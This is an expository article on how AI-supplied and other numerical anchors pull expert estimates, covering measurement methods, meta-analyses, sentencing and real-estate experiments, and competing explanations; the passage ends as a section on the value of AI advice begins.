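# Anchoring of expert numerical judgments on AI-supplied estimates

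## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical judgment to move toward a number, called the anchor, that the person saw or considered beforehand. A cost engineer who reads "700 million" before estimating the cost of a bridge will usually give a higher figure than she would have without seeing it. Researchers have found the same tendency in estimates of quantities, prices, damages and prison terms.

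The number an expert sees before making a judgment now often comes from an AI system. An image-analysis program gives a percentage for a tissue sample before the pathologist does, or a language model gives a forecaster a probability. Neither of the two relevant bodies of research fits these estimates neatly. The classic anchoring experiments used uninformative numbers, so any movement toward them had to be a mistake. Studies of advice-taking use estimates meant to be accurate, and the usual criticism is that people move too little toward them. This section uses "pull" to mean how far a shown number moves a judgment toward itself. The term is neutral because the distance alone does not establish whether the move was an error.

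### The wheel of fortune

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) made the effect famous with an experiment in which people estimated percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, which appeared random but was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. On the African countries question, the median estimate was 25 percent in the group that started from 10 and 45 percent in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

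An anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the series written from 8 down to 1 and 512 among those who saw it written from 1 up to 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted the result upward by far too little.

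A less famous experiment in the article is closer to what a professional forecaster faces. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named a value so low or so high that they would give 9 to 1 odds against the truth lying beyond it. A second group saw the median of those values and stated the odds themselves. If the way of asking made no difference, they should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring on the number in the question or on even odds. Even so, the second group was better calibrated when the judgments were checked against the true values. Events to which the first group had in effect given a 10 percent chance happened 24 percent of the time, while events to which the second group gave 34 percent on average happened 26 percent of the time.

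### Random numbers, interested parties and advice

The wheel experiment is convincing because the number has no bearing on the question. Anchors in the workplace are rarely irrelevant in this way, and how a sensible person should use a number depends on where it came from.

A random number has no diagnosticity, meaning that it contains no information about the quantity being estimated. The judge should ignore it, and any shift in the estimate toward it is an error.

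A number from an interested party, such as a seller's asking price or a plaintiff's claim for damages, usually carries information, but that party gains if the judge's estimate moves toward it. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, pooled experiments on bargaining. They begin with anchors that are plainly not evidence, such as 558 degrees in a question about whether the average temperature in San Francisco is higher or lower. An opening offer is harder to dismiss because it gives some information about what the other side knows and will accept. The judge has to work out how much of the number reflects that information and how much reflects the other side's interest in moving the estimate.

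An estimate offered as advice comes from a source answering the same question as the judge, so ignoring it discards evidence. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, describes anchoring as a heuristic that can backfire in some settings. Collins gives the example of a buyer who prices a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. This is anchoring, and it is a reasonable way to start estimating the price.

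AI estimates count as advice by default, but some may not deserve to. A model that has seen almost no relevant data may return a figure little better than a random number. A contractor may pass on the output of a tool whose settings the contractor chose. Advisers may also adjust their own numbers because they expect the client to see an AI estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models this last case mathematically. The adviser wants the client's final figure to land on a target and can predict what the client's personal AI assistant would answer if asked. The adviser's best recommendation is then shifted away from the AI's number. Suppose the target is 500 million, the client already leans toward 500 million, the AI would answer 700 million, and there is an even chance that the client asks it. If the client trusts their own figure, the adviser's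 and the AI's equally, the paper's formula gives a recommendation of about 438 million. The adviser chooses that number to bring the client's final figure close to the target, so the client would be wrong to take it as the adviser's honest estimate.

### The anchoring index

Anchoring research mostly uses two measures, one from each tradition. The anchoring index comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). In their procedure, a calibration group first estimates a set of uncertain quantities without seeing an anchor. The experimenters use the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors. New participants see one of the two, judge whether the true value is higher or lower, and give their own estimate. Choosing anchors by percentile makes them equally extreme on every question, whatever its units, so researchers can pool the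 results. Other experimenters choose anchors differently. *Anchoring effect*, a guide to running the experiment in a classroom, sets them one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's mean and estimates that 20 participants are enough to produce the effect reliably.

The index itself is a ratio of two gaps:

anchoring index = (typical estimate of the high-anchor group − typical estimate of the low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

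Suppose two groups of engineers price the same bridge. One group first sees a figure of 200 million and gives a median estimate of 380 million. The other first sees 800 million and gives a median of 560 million. The medians differ by 180 million and the anchors by 600 million, so the index is 180 ÷ 600, or 0.3. The index would be 0 if the anchors made no difference, and 1 if the medians were as far apart as the anchors. In the wheel experiment, the estimates were 20 points apart and the anchors 55, which gives an index of 0.36.

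A calibration group, which sees no anchor, makes it possible to measure the effect of each anchor separately. If engineers in this group gave a median of 400 million, the high anchor raised its group's median by 160 million out of a possible 400 million, a ratio of 0.4, while the low anchor lowered its group's median by only 20 million out of a possible 200 million, a ratio of 0.1. The overall index of 0.3 combines the two and so obscures the fact that nearly all of the movement was upward, which would matter to an organisation worried about inflated budgets.

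### The weight of advice

The other measure comes from a design called the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The judge makes an estimate, receives an estimate from an adviser, and then gives a final answer. The adviser can be a person, the average of a crowd, or a machine. Researchers on human-AI decisions have taken the design over almost unchanged. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence, saw what the AI predicted and why, and then decided again. With a yes-or-no answer the researcher can only count switches. With a numerical answer the researcher can measure how far the judge travelled, and Harvey and Fischer supplied the usual formula in 1997:

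weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advised number − first estimate)

An engineer first estimates that a bridge will cost 400 million, then sees an AI estimate of 700 million and revises her figure to 520 million. She has moved 120 million of the 300 million between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own figure and 1 if she had adopted the AI's. Her final estimate is therefore a weighted average of the two figures, 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 700 = 520.

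People tend to give advice less weight than this. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite a typical figure of about 0.3 from the older literature, most of it on advice from other people, and about 0.54 from a 2022 experiment in which general practitioners judged cancer risk with help from an AI system. Weights vary a good deal around the average. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and tested which features of the people and the task went with higher weights. Only having information that suggested the adviser was good made an independent difference.

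The anchoring index and the weight of advice rest on different comparisons, although a value of 0.4 on either can be described as people moving 40 percent of the way. The index compares separate groups randomly assigned to different numbers, whose members need not have formed an opinion beforehand. The weight of advice compares a person's estimate after seeing the advice with the one she committed to a few minutes earlier. A judge who has already committed to a figure may respond differently to the AI's estimate than one who has not, so a low weight of advice in a judge-advisor experiment does not guarantee a low anchoring index in an office where the AI's number appears first.

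### What the two measures miss

Some judges move away from the advice, and others move past it. An engineer who takes the AI's estimate of 700 million as a sign that the software inflates everything might cut her own figure from 400 million to 280 million, for a weight of −0.4. If she decides instead that the AI has identified a real problem but underestimated its cost, she might go to 820 million, for a weight of 1.4. Many researchers clip such values to 0 and 1. Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping may pull the average toward the middle of the scale and hide how strong the reactions were. They used a normalised version, which divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. This measure always stays between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of the move, so the engineer's cut to 280 million would also get a positive score.

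| Final estimate (first 400, AI 700) | Weight of advice | Clipped | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 520 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 700 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 820 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.78 |

The normalised measure gives the engineer who moved away from the AI's estimate about the same score as someone who moved a fifth of the way towards it. The anchoring index can also fall below 0, if the high-anchor group gives the lower estimates, or rise above 1, if the groups' estimates are further apart than their anchors. It also depends on which anchors the experimenter picked. If anchors of 200 and 2,000 million had produced estimates of 380 and 740 million, the gap between the estimates would have been twice as wide as in the first example, but the index would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.2.

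When the first estimate equals the advice, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, so those cases drop out of the data even though the advice may have had an effect. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, treat a rise in confidence as a second way of using advice. An engineer who estimated 700 and then saw the AI give the same figure may well defend it harder in the budget meeting. When the first estimate and the advice are close but not equal, a small change can produce a large weight. If she estimated 400 and the AI gave 410, a final figure of 430 would yield a weight of 3, though the change might only be rounding.

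The treatment of these small gaps can change a study's main result. Liu and Sinchaisri ran an online forecasting game in which 69 participants made a forecast about a city's affairs, saw a number labelled as coming from an enterprise AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then forecast again. When they calculated a weight for each round and averaged, the weights were 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. When they instead fitted a single weight per source to all the rounds in the same data, the weights were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which put the enterprise AI first. A fitted weight counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between forecast and advice, so rounds with wide gaps dominate. If one engineer is 10 million from the AI's estimate and does not move, and another is 300 million away and moves 120 million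 towards it, their average weight is 0.2 and their fitted weight is almost exactly 0.4. Exploratory tests on the averaged weights found no reliable difference between the sources, which is a reason to distrust any ranking of advisers that rests on a single method of calculation.

Different individual responses can also produce the same average. If ten engineers each move 40 percent of the way to the AI's estimate, the mean is 0.4, as it is when four copy the estimate and six ignore it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues reanalysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 judge-advisor studies with a model that separates declining advice, adopting it fully and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but studies differed widely, and in some of them more people declined than compromised. The difference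 matters to a safety reviewer because, when the AI is wrong, engineers who compromise take on only part of its error, while those who copy it take on all of it.

The weight also has no control group. People may change an estimate on a second look without any advice, but the formula attributes the whole revision to the adviser. This problem is worst when time passes between the two judgments. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Such estimates vary a good deal anyway, and the normalised measure counts chance drift in either direction as reliance. Partly to check that measure, they also fitted a regression that predicted the final estimate from the first estimate and the AI's figure. The AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. However,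 expert and AI estimates for the same image tend to agree, and when two predictors are correlated, it is hard to tell which of them influenced the final estimate.

Neither measure takes the true value into account, which is the most serious gap for anyone judging AI estimates. The engineer who went from 400 million to 520 million after seeing 700 million has a weight of 0.4 whatever the bridge ends up costing. If it costs 500 million, the AI helped her, since her error fell from 100 million to 20 million, though copying the AI would have left her 200 million out. If it costs 380 million, the AI hurt her, since her error rose from 20 million to 140 million. If it costs 750 million, she should have moved much further than she did. Judging whether 0.4 was too much requires a benchmark weight, the one that would make the combined estimate most accurate given the errors of both sources.

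Researchers who want to assess error therefore have to measure it separately. Liu and Sinchaisri calculate how far the first and final forecasts each were from the actual outcome, then subtract the final distance from the first, so that a positive result means improvement. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, reserve the word overreliance for relying on a system more than its abilities warrant, as when a user accepts a wrong output. The pathology experiment shows why a separate measure matters, since a single weight covers both the help and the harm the AI did. AI support made the experts more accurate overall, but in about 7 percent of the assisted estimates it moved a judgment from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side.

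### How large the effect is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, is the broadest summary of the anchoring literature. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. They collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was g = 0.825, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. It stayed large after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results rather than null ones.

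Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of answers within the groups. A value of 0.825 means that the averages of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differ by a little over four fifths of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the high-anchor group will give a larger number than a person picked at random from the low-anchor group about 72 times in 100, compared with 50 if the anchors had no effect. This is a large effect by the standards of experimental psychology. Because it compares people whose answers were pushed up with people whose answers were pushed down, the difference between either group and unanchored judgments will normally be smaller.

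The effect size g does not show how far estimates moved in dollars or days. The difference of 180 million between the two groups of engineers gives g = 0.825 if estimates within each group have a standard deviation of about 218 million. If the engineers agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 90 million, the same difference would give g = 2, and the anchoring index would still be 0.3. A study of specialists who largely agree can therefore report a larger effect size than a study of laypeople, even if the specialists' estimates moved less in money. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes such a case, a replication in which the groups' averages were closer together than in the original study but the reported effect size was larger. Differences in study design and in the calculation may partly explain this.

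The average also covers very different experiments. Schley and Weingarten report an I² of 93.73 percent, which means that nearly all the variation among the results reflects real differences in the effect rather than sampling error. The narrow confidence interval applies to the mean effect across these experiments and cannot be used to predict the effect in a particular office or with particular software.

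Anchoring effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something other than the quantity being estimated, and when people saw it without having to compare it with anything. The last of these, called incidental anchoring, once drew attention because it suggested that any number in view could shift a judgment. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reviews the evidence and finds that this claim does not hold up, unlike the standard effect, in which people might learn the price of the world's most expensive car and then guess the price of a BMW. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of what people will pay or accept for goods and found a moderate effect, which was weaker than early experiments had suggested and, again, stronger when the anchor was not random.

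Random numbers turn out to be among the weaker anchors, so the wheel of fortune is a poor emblem for the field. An AI estimate, by contrast, answers the expert's question in the units the expert uses, and the expert usually has to respond to it. Extrapolating from the wheel to a cost model would, if anything, understate how far the estimate moves the expert's judgment. It would also overstate how much of that movement is error.

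### What strengthens and weakens it

Comparisons across published studies can mislead because experimenters who pay for accuracy may also choose harder questions or different kinds of participants, and a meta-analysis cannot fully separate the effects of these choices. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addresses this problem. A metastudy varies many features of a design within one large data collection and randomly assigns participants to the versions, so that differences between versions can be interpreted as causal. This one had 1,968 participants and compared high and low anchors supplied by the experimenters. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan before they collected the data.

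The anchoring effect was larger under cognitive load, when a second task occupied participants' minds, and when anchors were further from the answers people would otherwise find reasonable. Debiasing instructions and less diagnostic anchors made it smaller. The precision of the anchor, information about the direction in which to adjust, incentives, and a page break between the anchor and the estimate had little or no effect. Participants who felt that they knew more about the subject moved less, but this was a correlation, and feeling knowledgeable is not the same as being an expert. The researchers read the pattern as favouring two of the rival explanations of anchoring, insufficient adjustment and noise. The noise explanation, which Lee and Morewedge tested in 11 experiments in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, is that an anchor has a larger effect when a person's sense of the plausible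 range is wide.

The metastudy and the meta-analysis disagree about incentives. In the meta-analysis, published studies that offered incentives report smaller anchoring effects, but in the metastudy, random assignment to incentives made little difference. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that presented both projects together, reported the same disagreement. The randomised result deserves more trust on this point, and it matches what Tversky and Kahneman found when they offered payoffs in 1974. It is discouraging for organisations that hope to reduce anchoring by paying bonuses for accurate forecasts.

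The finding on cognitive load is less certain. Röseler (2024) reports three replications of well-known anchoring experiments, with 657 participants in all. Each replicated the basic effect, but neither cognitive load, a forewarning about anchoring, nor a liking for effortful thinking changed it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, reports four further studies with 898 participants. They tested the prediction that people with less time to adjust stay closer to the anchor, and could not confirm it. Two of the four departed from the classic procedure, and in those two anchoring disappeared. The metastudy is larger than either set and varied its conditions side by side, so its result on load may well be right. Still, the common belief that hurried experts anchor more has less support than one might expect.

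The metastudy's exploratory analyses pointed to diagnosticity and extremity as the features most worth pursuing. An AI estimate can combine the two. An expert has good reason to regard a capable model's figure as diagnostic, and when the model is badly wrong, its figure will often be extreme. If the laboratory pattern carries over, the expert's estimate may shift furthest, in absolute terms, in some of the cases where the model has failed.

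## The view that a shown number distorts expert judgment

When Tversky and Kahneman asked people what share of United Nations members are African, a number shown beforehand pulled the answers toward it. Few people know the true share, and little depended on the answers. Many psychologists have since concluded that shown numbers have much the same effect on professionals judging familiar kinds of cases, and that the professionals are mostly unaware of it.

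On this view, an expert who cannot ignore a number she knows to be worthless has little chance of giving a plausible AI estimate the weight it deserves. A number from a throw of dice should get zero weight, and an expert who knows where it came from can see this without assessing the source. If her estimate still moves toward the number, she has failed at the easier task. Weighting an AI estimate is harder because the right weight is usually somewhere between zero and one, changes from case to case, and depends on errors in the model that she often cannot see.

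### Prison sentences and dice

The best-known evidence comes from German lawyers. In 2001 Englich and Mussweiler gave trial judges, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. A first-year computer science student played the prosecutor, so the demand had no legal expertise behind it. *Anchoring effect* reports that judges who considered the 34-month demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered the 12-month demand. The demands were 22 months apart, so the anchoring index was a little under 0.36, about the same as for the wheel of fortune.

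A judge in that experiment could still have assumed that the researchers had chosen a realistic figure for the student to demand. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tried to rule this out in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*. In Study 1, a journalist asked one group whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than one year, and asked the other group the same question about three years. Judges should not take guidance on sentencing from journalists, but the group asked about three years gave longer sentences. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* puts the difference at 32 percent.

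*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of this research, describes the procedure of Studies 2 and 3, which used a fictitious case about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Legal experts helped write the case. The participants in Study 2 were judges and prosecutors at a professional conference, with an average of 13 years' experience. They read the file and the relevant passages of the penal code, then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions stated that the figure was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants rated the demand as too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence as if they were the judge. The sentences ranged from acquittal to twelve months on probation. Participants who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences than those who saw the three-month demand.

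Some participants might not have believed that the demand was random, so in Study 3 junior lawyers threw dice themselves and wrote the result into their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Sentences ranged from one to twelve months on probation and were again longer after the higher number. Afterwards, 79 percent said that the demand was not relevant to their decision. Englich suggests that some of the other 21 percent were admitting that the dice had influenced them, since the question came after they had passed sentence.

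The experienced judges and prosecutors in Study 2 only read that their number was random, while the people who threw dice in Study 3 had just begun to work on criminal cases. Saying that veteran judges threw dice before choosing a sentence would confuse the two studies.

Some of the samples were also very small. InThinking, a teaching site, describes an experiment from the 2001 research with 19 young judges who had about nine months' experience on average. With nine or ten people in each group, one or two unusually long or short sentences can shift the average noticeably. Small samples are a bigger problem for the claim that experience made no difference, because a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

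Larger studies support the general finding. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, report experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries, whose decisions in hypothetical cases shifted with misleading reference numbers. Bystranowski and colleagues have pooled legal experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. These studies test the same idea with different cases and numbers. A direct replication of the dice study, with the same file and new lawyers, would be a better test of whether dice rolls affect judgment, but there does not seem to be a well-known one. The claim that misleading numbers move judges is therefore better supported than the claim that openly random numbers do.

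Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science* describes an experiment in which judges from Ohio, Texas and Canada set a fine for a noisy nightclub. They set a much higher fine when the club was named Club 11,866 than when it was named Club 58. This result deserves particular caution because a number in a name is an incidental anchor, and claims about incidental anchors have not held up well.

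Another objection is that the participants judged cases on paper, where their sentences sent nobody to prison, and that real judges do not throw dice before sentencing. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack anticipated the point about dice. In a passage quoted in The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, they note that judges constantly come across suggested sentences that should not affect them, from the media, visitors to the court or their own families. Englich tested one such source and found that sentences were longer after a spectator shouted "Give him five years in jail!" than after "Set him free!"

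Englich also cites analyses of real court files in which judges gave heavy weight to what the prosecution had requested. This evidence is weaker than it looks because prosecutors presumably ask for more in worse cases, so judges who ignored the requests and considered only the facts would produce a similar correlation. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assigned the demands at random, but they are less realistic.

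Sentencing also differs from most of the judgments for which people use AI estimates, because there is no correct sentence. People can eventually check an engineer's cost estimate against the actual cost, but nobody can show that the shoplifter deserved five months rather than eight. The experiments instead reveal unfairness between defendants, who might receive different sentences on identical facts because of an irrelevant number.

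### Influence that experts do not notice

In a criminal trial, the defence lawyer can counter an inflated prosecution demand by arguing for a lower sentence. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this safeguard in a 2005 experiment. Defence lawyers read a rape case with a prosecution demand of 34 or 12 months and then, acting for the defendant, recommended a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences. None reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor, and they described strategies such as rebutting the prosecution or demanding the lowest possible sentence.

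The researchers then showed the case with both demands to a new group of judges and prosecutors. Each participant saw a real defence recommendation from the first group and the prosecution demand that had preceded it. Sentences again moved toward the prosecutor's figure. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, most of the movement passed through the defence's recommendation. This estimate is less certain than the basic effect because the researchers did not vary the defence's recommendation independently. Still, the experiment suggests a risk for any office that relies on second opinions. If two engineers both see an AI's estimate of 700 million before giving their own, the second may seem to confirm the first even though the AI's number has influenced both.

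Participants with experience of criminal cases felt much more certain of their sentences than those without it, but participants' certainty was unrelated to how much the number influenced their sentences. An expert's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to whether an anchor had affected her judgment.

Englich and Rost (2006) then varied the defence's arguments. They used a pretest with experienced judges to find the three strongest and three weakest arguments for the shoplifter, and gave each participant one of the two sets. When asked, participants could tell which arguments were strong. The prosecutor's number affected their sentences, but the quality of the arguments had no detectable effect. If AI estimates work similarly, an expert could recognise that a model's reasoning was poor and still end up closer to its figure.

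The order of the demands did matter. When the defence spoke first and asked for one month, it made no detectable difference whether the prosecutor then asked for three months or nine. Englich does not consider this a solution, because the defence's number would probably anchor the judges instead.

### Nuclear war and house prices

Critics of the early experiments often complained that participants had never thought about the questions and did not care about the answers. In the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes a survey he designed to address this complaint. Between 1985 and 1987 he asked more than 2,000 people to estimate the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before estimating, some said whether it was above or below 1 percent, others said whether it was above or below 90 or 99 percent, and a third group saw no number. The low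 anchor produced lower estimates than no anchor, and the high anchors produced higher ones. Neither concern about nuclear war nor familiarity with the subject seemed to change this. However, few of the respondents are likely to have been experts, and there is no agreed way to calculate such a probability.

Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested professionals on a question they answered for a living. They had dozens of estate agents visit one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona, which an official appraisal had valued at 74,900 and 135,000 dollars. Each agent had 20 minutes to look round and a ten-page packet with the usual information, including details of nearby houses that had recently sold. The packets for each house were identical except for the listing price, which was 11 to 12 percent below the appraisal, 4 percent below, 4 percent above, or 11 to 12 percent above. The agents then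 gave four figures. Their average answers for the more expensive house, in dollars, were:

| Agents' average figure | Listed at 119,900 | Listed at 129,900 | Listed at 139,900 | Listed at 149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | 114,204 | 126,772 | 125,041 | 128,754 |
| Selling price to advertise | 117,745 | 127,836 | 128,530 | 130,981 |
| Reasonable price to pay | 111,454 | 123,209 | 124,653 | 127,318 |
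| Lowest acceptable offer | 111,136 | 122,254 | 121,884 | 123,818 |

The average appraisal rose by 14,550 dollars between the lowest and highest listing prices, which were 30,000 dollars apart. That is an anchoring index of just under 0.5, and the other three rows give values between 0.42 and 0.53. Most of the rise, 12,568 dollars, came between the lowest listing price and the next, while the remaining 20,000 dollars in listing price added only 1,982. The agents may have taken a very low price as a sign that something was wrong with the house, or refused to go much above what neighbouring sales would support. Chance may also have shaped the pattern, because the dozens of agents were spread over two houses and four prices. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found a larger index of 0.67 among professional agents.

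Northcraft and Neale also asked the agents for the three main considerations behind their figures. Only about one in ten mentioned the listing price. Supporters of the distortion view take this to mean that the agents did not know what had influenced them. Plous thinks this is likely true of many of them, but says some may have been reluctant to admit relying on someone else's price. Some agents may also have knowingly given the price some weight, but not enough to list it among their top three considerations.

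Unlike a dice roll, a listing price normally carries information about the house. The researchers had manipulated the price, but the agents had no reason to suspect this, so some movement toward it was sensible, and the experiment cannot show how much was excessive. This weakens the argument about AI, because most AI estimates are also informative. The dice study shows that people can give weight to an irrelevant number, but it does not follow that they give too much to an estimate that should get a weight of 0.6. Random anchors also have relatively weak effects, which suggests that people make some allowance for the source.

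The distortion view can still hold even if experts treat some numbers differently from others. An engineer who does not realise that the AI's estimate has influenced her cannot deliberately correct for it, even when she later learns that the model was unreliable. The estate agents' answers suggest, but do not prove, that this could be common.

### Insufficient adjustment

Psychologists disagree about how an anchor moves an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect as insufficient adjustment. Suppose an engineer believes that a bridge could plausibly cost between 350 and 500 million, and then sees an AI estimate of 700 million. She starts from 700 million, decides it is too high, and lowers it until she reaches a figure that seems plausible. That figure will be close to 500 million, the top of her range. Had she started from 200 million, she would have adjusted upward and stopped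 close to 350 million.

This explanation does not easily account for anchors that are already plausible. If the AI's estimate were 450 million, the engineer would have no reason to adjust it, but *Anchoring effect* points out that plausible anchors move people's estimates too. The anchors of three and nine months, for example, were both within the range of sentences that judges gave the shoplifter.

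Röseler and colleagues turned the idea into a simple mathematical model. Each step away from the anchor has the same size and takes the same time, and the person makes a limited number of steps:

distance from anchor = step size × number of steps completed so far, up to the maximum number of steps

If the engineer takes off 50 million every two seconds and stops after four steps, she will be at 600 million after five seconds and 500 million after eight. If she is interrupted at five seconds, her answer should be closer to the anchor.

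Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies and failed to confirm it. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing figures of about half or double the true length. Estimates with high anchors exceeded those with low anchors by an average of 1,629 kilometres under a time limit and 1,507 kilometres without one. The 122-kilometre gap between the two conditions could easily be chance. In another study, 368 people answered classic anchoring questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood. People under time pressure took about 4 seconds per answer and the others about 10, but the anchors had a similar effect on both groups. Across all four studies, the average correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

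The other two studies are harder to interpret because the usual anchoring effect did not appear. In one, people marked distances between cities on a visual scale and had between 4 and 22 seconds for each. Their answers moved away from the anchors, and raising an anchor by 100 kilometres lowered the estimate by about 56 kilometres. In the other, 60 people chose between two possible counts of the letter "b" in a grid, and the anchor had no reliable effect on their choices.

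These results count against the model of one-way adjustment over time, but they do not rule it out. The model does not specify how long a step takes, so all the adjustment could happen in a fraction of a second. The time limit in the river study shortened the task, but on the researchers' main check, it did not make participants more likely to report that they had hurried. In other experiments, people who recorded each step of their reasoning reported moving gradually away from the anchor. Röseler and colleagues still favour some form of adjustment, but suggest that people may move back and forth, going too far from the anchor and then returning part of the way.

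None of the four studies tested experts on their own subject. If the result applies to experts, giving an engineer longer to think about the AI's estimate will not by itself reduce its influence. *Anchoring effect* describes an earlier experiment in which anchors still affected people's answers a week later.

### Selective recall

Mussweiler and Strack proposed a different explanation, which they called selective accessibility. A judge deciding whether a rape case deserves more or less than five years first considers whether five years might be right. This brings to mind facts that would justify such a sentence, such as the defendant's use of force. When she then sets the sentence, those facts come to mind more easily than mitigating ones, so she makes it longer. An engineer who sees an estimate of 700 million might similarly think of poor soil and rising steel prices before anything that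 would keep the cost down. Expertise would offer little protection, because an expert can think of more facts that fit the anchor.

Study 4 of *Playing dice with criminal sentences* tested this explanation. Legal professionals again threw dice to obtain the prosecutor's demand and compared it with the sentence they thought right. Before giving their own sentence, they sorted words as incriminating or exculpatory as quickly as they could. They recognised incriminating words much faster after a high demand than after a low one, as the explanation predicts.

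Later research has been unfavourable to the selective recall theory. Study 4 resembles an earlier experiment in which people recognised words such as "Mercedes" faster after considering a high price for an average car. In 2019, Harris and colleagues failed to replicate a key result from the paper that reported the car experiment. Theirs is the only attempt listed in FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, Bahník (2021) asked people to name an example after considering an anchor, and did not find that the anchor brought matching examples to mind. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. Neither set of experiments tested lawyers on a case they had just read, so Study 4's finding could still hold for lawyers, but it is now rather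 isolated support for the theory.

### Distorted scales and noisy judgments

Frederick and Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor changes how large other numbers seem. After an engineer has considered 700 million, 400 million may seem modest. If she thinks the bridge is fairly expensive, she now needs a larger number to say so. Selective recall would change what she believes about the bridge itself, but on this theory the anchor distorts only her figure, and she could still rank the bridge correctly against other projects.

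The theory implies that an anchor should have little effect on an answer given in different units, and Frederick and Mochon found no anchoring when the units differed. Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges imposed shorter sentences when they worked in months rather than years. This shows that the scale can affect a professional's judgment, but it does not directly test how anchors work.

Lee and Morewedge's explanation starts from noise, the variation in a person's answers when nothing relevant has changed. An expert rarely has a single figure in mind. Suppose an AI estimates a cost of 700 million. An engineer whose data limit the cost to between 390 and 410 million can move only slightly toward that estimate before she reaches a figure she knows to be unreasonable. If any figure from 250 to 650 million seems defensible to her, she can move much further. Noise would explain why some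 judgments move so much more than others, but not why they move toward the anchor at all.

Sentencing fits this pattern. Experienced judges who read the shoplifting file gave anything from acquittal to 15 months in prison, and those who read the rape file gave anything from acquittal to five and a half years. This disagreement suggests that the facts and the penal code left considerable room for judgment, although it doesn't show how uncertain each judge was. If noise matters as much as Lee and Morewedge believe, the courtroom experiments overstate how far an AI estimate would move an engineer pricing a standard road bridge from recent contracts. They may be a reasonable guide to how far it would move her if she were pricing a type of bridge that nobody had built before.

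## The view that moving toward an AI estimate is usually sensible

An engineer who is unsure what a new type of bridge will cost has more to gain from a second estimate, even if, as the distortion view holds, she is also easy to mislead. If her estimate could easily be wrong by 150 million and the AI's estimates are usually within 50 million of the final cost, she should move most of the way toward the AI's estimate.

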